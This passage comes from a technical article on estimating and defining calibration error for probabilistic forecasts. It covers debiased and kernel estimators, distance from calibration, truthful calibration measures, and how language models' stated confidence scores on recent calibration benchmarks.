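For A, each group has a squared gap of 0.01 and a correction of $0.8\times0.2/49$, or about 0.0033. Subtracting the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to about 0.0067, and its square root from 0.1 to about 0.082. The subtraction can also make a group's term negative. If it had rained on 14 of the 50 days when A said 0.3, that group's term would have been $0.0004-0.0041=-0.0037$.

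The correction greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose a model uses $B$ different probabilities, each reasonably often, and one wants to estimate its squared error $\mathcal E^2$ to within half its value. Kumar and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, $B/\mathcal E^2$ cases are enough for the plug-in estimator and $\sqrt B/\mathcal E^2$ for the debiased one. With 100 probabilities, these are $100/\mathcal E^2$ and $10/\mathcal E^2$. The debiased estimator needs fewer cases because the errors that remain after the correction have different signs and partly cancel across groups, while the plug-in biases are all positive and add up.

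Subtracting noise does nothing about gaps that cancel within a bin. A has no such gaps, because A uses only two probabilities, and Kumar and colleagues' solution is to make other models more like A. Their *scaling-binning calibrator* uses three separate parts of the recalibration data:

1. Fit a smooth recalibration function, such as a sigmoid.
2. Divide its outputs into $B$ bins with equal numbers of cases.
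3. Replace every output in a bin with the bin's average output.

The recalibrated model then outputs only $B$ different probabilities, so one can check each directly. Histogram binning has the same advantage, but its observed frequencies are noisier than averages of fitted values. With 1,000 recalibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning gave a 35 percent lower calibration error than histogram binning.

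Merging forecasts does cost some resolution, which can raise the Brier score.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

No estimator can reliably measure calibration error for every model without merging forecasts, because models with very different errors can produce samples that look the same. For example, a model's forecasts might all be very close to 0.5 and never repeat. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, the squared calibration error is essentially 0. But if the exact forecast determines the outcome, and the forecasts that lead to 1 and those that lead to 0 are mixed so finely and haphazardly that the outcomes look like coin tosses, the squared calibration error is 0.25.

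Because no forecast appears twice, the data look the same in both worlds. Any estimator therefore has the same expected value in both, and must be biased by at least 0.125 in one of them. Adapting earlier work by Angelopoulos and colleagues, Chatterjee and Barber show more generally that if a model's forecasts can take any value in an interval around $c$, every estimator of the squared error has a worst-case bias of at least $c(1-c)/2$, whatever the sample size. A usable estimator has to assume something about how the true frequency varies with the forecast.

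*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that absolute gaps also have no unbiased estimator, even for a model that always predicts 0.5. If the true frequency is $\theta$, the expected value of any estimate based on $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$. The absolute error $|\theta-0.5|$ is not a polynomial, because it has a corner at 0.5. The squared error $(\theta-0.5)^2$ is a polynomial, which is why the debiasing correction can work there.

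### Isotonic regression and kernel smoothing

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, draw a reliability diagram called CORP, which needs no choice of bins. It uses the mild assumption that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The method, isotonic regression, sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case as its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, it merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall. If six outcomes in order of forecast are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second, third and fourth merge, and the recalibrated probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

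Dimitriadis and colleagues applied CORP to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger. For one forecasting system, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked very different, whereas CORP gives a single diagram. For the European weather centre's system, CORP merged the forecasts between 17 and 38 percent into one group and those between 40 and 81 percent into another. It rained 12.5 percent of the time after forecasts in the first group and 48 percent of the time after those in the second.

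CORP also gives a number, the Brier score of the forecasts minus the Brier score of their recalibrated versions. This is a squared error, with no square root taken. It was 0.066 for the European system and 0.017 for a simple statistical model, and for A it is 0.01, the same as Murphy's reliability term. It can't be negative, but chance still inflates it because the method scores the improvement on the same outcomes it used to fit the recalibration. In the six-case example, the recalibrated probabilities match three of the outcomes perfectly.

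Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a kernel, a bell-shaped curve that blends each case with its neighbours. For forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the measure is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\frac1n\int_0^1\Big|\sum_{i}K_\sigma(t-f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\Big|\,dt .$$

The kernel $K_\sigma$ spreads each residual $y_i-f_i$ over a width of about $\sigma$, with reflection at 0 and 1 to keep the spread within that interval. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their forecasts are close together relative to $\sigma$. The method sets $\sigma$ equal to the resulting error, so the user does not choose it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that a binary search finds this value efficiently, and cautions that a different measure, with a fixed width of 0.01, has the same name.

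A's rain forecasts are too high at both 0.9 and 0.3, so the gaps don't cancel and smooth ECE is 0.1. A's confidences are 0.1 too high at 0.9 and 0.1 too low at 0.7, so the gaps partly cancel and smooth ECE is about 0.08. The measure uses absolute gaps, so it needs no root. Błasiok and Nakkiran also draw a reliability diagram from the smoothed data that shows the measure's value. They prove that smooth ECE is a consistent measure of distance from calibration, which is how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. This distance is related to calibration error but is not the same quantity.

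### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

Chatterjee and Barber propose an estimator, rankECE, that has neither bins nor a kernel width. It sorts the cases by forecast and multiplies each residual by the next one:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)}-f_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)}-f_{(i+1)}\big),$$

where $(i)$ is the case with the $i$-th lowest forecast. If the model is 0.1 too high in some region, two neighbours there each have an expected residual of $-0.1$. Their outcomes are independent, so the expected product is 0.01, the squared gap. Squaring a single residual would also pick up the randomness of its outcome. What rankECE estimates is the squared error, without a root. The basic formula assumes that no two forecasts are equal, so A's forecasts would need the extended version for ties.

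On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total rise and fall of the gap $r(z)$ between $z=0$ and $z=1$. Its accuracy therefore relies on the gap not fluctuating too much for the sample size. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the gap alternates between $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ through 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. Ten bins capture at most 0.016 of it, however much data there is. With 10,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.0379.

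A single rankECE estimate is noisy, however. For the calibrated model with uniform forecasts and 1,000 cases, the paper's large-sample formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.0058. The 15-bin plug-in estimate averages 0.0025 instead of 0, but its standard deviation is only about 0.001, so it will usually be closer to the true value. For cases with the same forecast, the debiased estimator equals the average product over every pair of residuals. The rankECE estimator uses only adjacent pairs, which improves resolution but discards information.

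The experiments show less about this noise, because the results are averages over 100 repetitions. Chatterjee and Barber tested four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and treated a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the true value. On average, rankECE came closer to that value than binning did, although using a fixed ten bins also did well for two of the four models.

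### Measuring what recalibration removes

Berta and colleagues start from the same idea as CORP: calibration error is the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. Their estimator, V-ECE, fits a recalibration on four fifths of the data and measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every case has been in the held-out part. A poor recalibration improves the held-out forecasts less than the best one would, so the estimate is on average too low rather than too high. (Setting negative estimates to zero, as Berta and colleagues do, weakens this guarantee slightly.)

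With the Brier score as the loss, the result is the squared error. No fixed proper scoring rule gives the absolute error, so V-ECE uses a rule that changes with the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, if $\hat g(f)$ is the recalibrated version of forecast $f$, the estimate comes down to

$$\frac1n\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(f_i)-f_i\big)\,(y_i-f_i).$$

Only the direction of the correction matters. For A, any recalibration that lowers both 0.9 and 0.3 gives the correct estimate of 0.1, even if it lowers 0.9 to 0.5. In the squared version, the size of the correction matters too. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.8 does not improve the Brier score, so the estimated error at that forecast would be 0. The default recalibration is temperature scaling followed by a correction from boosted decision trees.

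To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They took 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers of tabular data, trained another model to predict the outcomes from each classifier's forecasts, and drew new outcomes from that model's probabilities. Those probabilities are the true frequencies for the new outcomes, though they may be rougher than the true frequencies for the original outcomes.

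For more than two classes, the default V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators on all three errors tested, which were absolute, L2 and squared. L2 here is the average length of the vector of gaps, with the root taken separately for each case. The only other estimator from earlier work, a kernel estimator, was too high 99 percent of the time. V-ECE typically recovered about 70 percent of the absolute and L2 errors but only 30 percent of the squared error.

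Binning does much better in the binary results. On absolute error, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary binned ECE using 15 equal-count bins, and a V-ECE variant with a simpler recalibration was slightly better than both. Binning is also more than 10,000 times faster, although V-ECE needs only about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases. On squared error, V-ECE beats the debiased estimator in the paper's main text. A table in the appendix contradicts both results, showing V-ECE ahead of equal-count bins on absolute error and tied with the debiased estimator on squared error, so the benchmark doesn't settle which of these is best for two classes.

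The appendix table shows how much in-sample fitting can inflate an estimate. CORP's miscalibration term was too high 99 percent of the time, typically by a factor of about four. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median absolute error of 0.012, and chance affects the estimate most when the true error is small.

Inflated estimates can still rank models correctly. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight binary models for each dataset by absolute error, the rankings from smooth ECE had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true ones, against 0.62 for V-ECE. With more than two classes, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.82 on absolute error. Roelofs and colleagues had reason to expect bias to affect rankings, because it depends on the distribution of confidences, which recalibration changes. When they compared three recalibration methods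 on ten networks, 15-bin ECE and ECE-sweep ranked different methods first for three of the networks. Both findings may be right, since choosing between recalibrated versions of one network usually means comparing very small errors.

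## Measures that reward honest forecasts, and the scoring of language models, 2022 to 2026

Some problems with calibration error lie in the quantity itself, so better estimators can't fix them. Forecaster B, who says 0.5 every day, has a calibration error of 0. Suppose B instead says 0.501 on every rainy day and 0.499 on every dry one. The forecasts have barely changed, but rain always follows 0.501 and never follows 0.499, so the calibration error is 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of example to show that calibration error is discontinuous. Binning doesn't help much, because with equal-width bins the ECE is 0 if the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 if it is even.

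Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list four properties one might want from a calibration measure. A low value should make the forecasts safe to act on, and the measure should be possible to estimate from a sample, change little when the forecasts change slightly, and extend beyond yes-or-no events. Calibration error has only the first property, and Gopalan and Hu know of no measure that has all four.

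### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues start from the question of how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For a forecaster $f$, the *distance from calibration* is

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\mathbb E\,|f(X)-g(X)| ,$$

where $X$ is whatever the forecaster knows about the day. The forecaster who says 0.499 and 0.501 is only 0.001 away from one who always says 0.5, so the distance is at most 0.001.

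Finding the nearest calibrated forecaster can require knowledge of $X$, and a record usually contains only forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such a record pins down the distance only to within a square. Ignoring constant factors, the same record could fit a distance of 0.01 or of 0.1. They call a measure *consistent* if powers of the distance bound it from above and below, and one of the consistent measures is the *smooth calibration error*:

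$$\text{smCE}(f)=\sup_{w}\ \mathbb E\big[w(f)\,(Y-f)\big].$$

The weight $w$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and the supremum is the largest error that any allowed choice of weights gives. Without further restriction this would be ordinary calibration error, since $w$ could be 1 wherever the forecasts are too low and $-1$ wherever they are too high. Smooth calibration error requires $w$ to change no faster than the forecast does. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, so the two errors almost cancel and the result is about 0.0005.

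This is a different measure from the kernel-based smooth ECE. For forecaster A's confidences it is 0.01, where smooth ECE was about 0.08.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that people who keep using bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 15 bins, the added width is 0.067, which is larger than many published ECE values.

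### When nearly calibrated forecasts lead to bad decisions

Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast probability of rain is at least 0.5 will take it at 0.501 but not at 0.499. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, point out that because the best action flips at a threshold, a measure that changes smoothly with the forecasts can miss large losses.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which the decisions are wrong every time. It rains on 75 percent of days, and a forecaster who always said 0.75 would be calibrated. Instead the forecaster says $0.75-\varepsilon$ on every rainy day and $0.75+\varepsilon$ on every dry day. The distance from calibration is at most $\varepsilon$, but calibration error is

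$$0.75\,(0.25+\varepsilon)+0.25\,(0.75+\varepsilon)=\tfrac38+\varepsilon .$$

Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.75 will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every rainy one. That threshold is right for a person who loses 0.75 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.25 by getting wet, and that person's average loss is 3/8. Carrying the umbrella every day would halve the loss to 3/16, and carrying it only when the forecast is below 0.75 would reduce the loss to zero.

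Rossellini and colleagues call a measure *testable* if one can estimate it reliably from finite data, and *actionable* if a small value guarantees good decisions. Calibration error is actionable but not testable, and distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. Their compromise, *cutoff calibration error*, looks for the range of forecasts with the largest net error:

$$\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}(f)=\sup_{\text{intervals } I}\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(Y-f)\,\mathbf 1\{f\in I\}\big]\Big| .$$

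The average runs over all cases, including those outside the interval, so an error in a rarely used range counts for little. In the umbrella example, an interval that contains only the rainy-day forecast gives about $0.75\times0.25=3/16$. The table compares the three measures there and for forecaster A:

| | Calibration error | Smooth calibration error | Cutoff calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
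| A, chance of rain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, confidence | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Umbrella example, tiny $\varepsilon$ | 0.375 | 0 | 0.1875 |

At any threshold, a person who takes the forecasts at face value is guaranteed to lose at most $2\Delta_{\text{cutoff}}$ more than under the best *monotone* reinterpretation, meaning one that never reverses the order of the forecasts. In the umbrella example, the best monotone rule is to carry the umbrella every day, so the excess loss is 3/16, within the limit of 3/8. The guarantee does not cover the rule of carrying it only after lower forecasts, because that rule is not monotone. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. In return, the cutoff measure's estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the distribution of the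 forecasts.

Another remedy is for users to add random noise to a forecast before acting on it. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends earlier results showing that smooth calibration error then limits their losses. In the umbrella example, noise much wider than $\varepsilon$ would make the user carry the umbrella on about half of all days, wet or dry, for a loss of 3/16. That is as good as acting on a constant 0.75, but the noise removes the information in the tiny differences. The guarantee is also loose because it depends on the square root of the smooth calibration error, so an error of 0.01 limits the excess loss only to the order of 0.1.

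Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, wanted a guarantee against every reinterpretation, monotone or not, and for every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They first show that this is impossible if users act on the exact forecasts. If calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, no forecast in a sample occurs twice, so each has a single outcome, and a reinterpretation chosen in hindsight could replace every forecast with its outcome. A measure that covers every reinterpretation must therefore be at least 1/9 on the sample, however large the sample, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

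The way out is again to coarsen the forecasts. Under their *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), the user rounds each forecast up or down at random to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged, and then acts. The definition chooses $m$ among the powers of two so that the rounding error $1/m$ roughly matches the calibration loss that remains. The user's regret is then at most four times the SCDL. Bairaktari and colleagues compare the guarantees and the rates at which sampling error shrinks for calibrated forecasts:

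| Measure | Reinterpretations covered | Sampling error with $n$ cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | None | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Its square root | All, if users coarsen the forecasts | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Binned ECE and smooth ECE | All, if users coarsen the forecasts | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| SCDL | All, if users round the forecasts | at most $n^{-1/2}\log n$ |

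The rates omit constants. If those constants were equal, the logarithm in SCDL's bound would keep it from falling below the rate for binned ECE until about 20 million cases. The experiments are more encouraging, since SCDL had the smallest sampling variance in most settings. Unlike cutoff calibration error, it also still tracked users' regret when the best reinterpretation was not monotone.

### Honest forecasts can score worse

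Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. A measure is *truthful* if its expected value on a finite sample is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Calibration measures are generally not truthful. The Brier score is, but it does not measure calibration alone.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider people whose true probabilities of some event are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports those probabilities, which all differ. Without bins, the observed frequency at each forecast is therefore 0 or 1, so every gap between forecast and frequency is at least 1/3, and the average gap is about 0.48. A forecaster who says 0.5 for everyone has a single gap, which averages about 0.013 with 1,000 people and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

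Binning narrows the difference but does not remove it. With 15 equal-width bins, the honest forecasts fall into five bins of about 200 people each, and sampling noise gives them an ECE of about 0.028. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores about 0.013. Even a constant forecast of 0.51, which is miscalibrated, averages about 0.015, lower than the honest forecasts. Hartline and colleagues prove that for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

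Their alternative, *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), divides the forecasts at a random point $q$, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. It adds up the forecast errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all possible values of $q$:

$$\text{ATB}=\mathbb E_q\left[\frac1{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i:\,f_i<q}(f_i-y_i)\Big)^2+\frac1{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i:\,f_i\ge q}(f_i-y_i)\Big)^2\right].$$

For A's rain forecasts, both groups land in the same bin with probability 0.4, which gives $0.1^2=0.01$, and in different bins with probability 0.6, which gives $0.05^2+0.05^2=0.005$. A's ATB is therefore $0.4\times0.01+0.6\times0.005=0.007$, and B's is 0.

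The proof of truthfulness needs only the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. If the true probabilities are $p_i$, the expected squared total in a bin $S$ is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}(f_i-y_i)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_{i\in S}(f_i-p_i)\Big)^2+\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The last term, summed over both bins, does not depend on the bin boundary or the forecasts. The forecaster can influence only the first term, and honest reports make it zero. Ordinary binned squared error is not truthful because it divides each squared total by the number of cases in the bin, which lets a forecaster reduce the noise by putting the forecasts into fewer bins. If all bins hold the same number of cases, the division makes no difference, and binned squared error is truthful too.

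But truthfulness does little to help a calibration measure separate informative forecasts from uninformative ones. Constant forecasts like B's are calibrated, so no calibration measure should penalize them heavily. In the example, honest reports have an expected ATB of $0.241/n$ and the constant 0.5 has $0.25/n$. Chance moves the constant's score by about $0.35/n$, so the constant may well score better in any one sample. The expected Brier scores are 0.241 and 0.25, and that gap does not shrink as the sample grows. With 1,000 people, the gap is about three times its standard deviation. A proper score still seems the better tool for rewarding forecasts that are both honest and informative.

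*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to many classes. Scoring each class separately keeps the measure truthful, but scoring only the top class does not, because the forecaster's report determines which class is on top. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.16. Honest reports contribute noise of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ per case, while reports that put the second class on top with a confidence of 0.34 contribute only $0.34\times0.66=0.224$. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the classification error rate divided by $n$.

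They also compared versions of one small image network trained on different subsets of CIFAR-100. When the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed with the usual confidence-based error but stayed the same with the truthful errors. The rankings from the truthful errors are probably stable partly because they reflect the variance term, not just calibration. That term dominates when models are nearly calibrated and is smaller for more informative forecasts.

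All this assumes that the forecaster commits to every forecast before seeing any outcome. A weather forecaster sees yesterday's weather before forecasting today's, which creates new opportunities to gain from dishonest forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure in this setting can be exactly truthful and also tend to zero for calibrated forecasts but not for miscalibrated ones.

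They illustrate the proof with $n$ fair coin flips followed by $n$ events that are certain to happen. With probability $2^{-n}$, every flip comes up 0. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for each flip and 1 for each certain event, so every forecast of 0.5 is followed by a 0. A forecaster who dishonestly keeps saying 0.5 in this case has a perfectly calibrated record, because half of the events forecast at 0.5 happen. If the measure does not depend on the order of events and gives calibrated records better scores, the dishonest forecaster does better in this case and no worse in others. The full proof handles measures that depend on order by changing the record one step at a time.

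The practical harm may be small, because such opportunities can be extremely rare. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows.

### Language models that state their confidence

Scoring a language model's calibration requires a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that most benchmarks already supply both for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Open-ended answers are harder to judge, because many different texts can be acceptable and a text can be partly right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed the public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash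 and Qwen3, and found that none gave a calibration figure, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had.

The confidence can come from several places, and ECE may not show which source is most useful. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions with three signals:

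- the confidence that the model states when asked;
- the output of a simple classifier, or probe, that reads the model's internal state;
- the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question.

Across all the test questions available for each signal, ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, differences well within sampling error. But these figures cover different sets of questions. On the 842 questions for which all three signals were available, the results were:

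| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence, but the worst ECE. The models answered 28 percent of these questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 0.28 would have had a Brier score of 0.202. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 0.5 after recalibration. Its ECE was low largely because it stayed near the overall success rate, as forecaster B does. Some of the resolution of every signal probably reflects differences in difficulty between the question sets, rather than the ability to tell right from wrong answers within one set.

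Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They tried a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. Rank correlations between the three ranged from $-0.07$ to 0.25. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but it passed in about a quarter of those cases when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Under those rules, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds.

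ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state a probability with each answer to 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

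The last column below is the Brier score that each would get by always stating its own overall accuracy $a$, which is $a(1-a)$:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
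| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
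| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

(GPT-5 Standard, High and Low are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.)

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration and call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model. But the score also depends on accuracy and resolution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie at 0.103 for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, which would have brought its score down to 0.143 even with a constant confidence. Claude's stated probabilities improved on a constant by 0.079, against 0.040 for Gemini, and the volunteer's improved on it by 0.103, the most of all.

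The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with a guesser who says 25 percent and is right a quarter of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than that guesser, but better than it would have by stating its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by doing that.

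The top of the ranking is different in the ECE column, where the volunteer is first and GPT-5 Standard is the best model. These differences are too small to interpret. With 200 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were spread evenly between 0.25 and 1 would have an average ECE of about 0.065 from sampling noise alone. Repeating the same 200 questions three times does little to reduce that noise.
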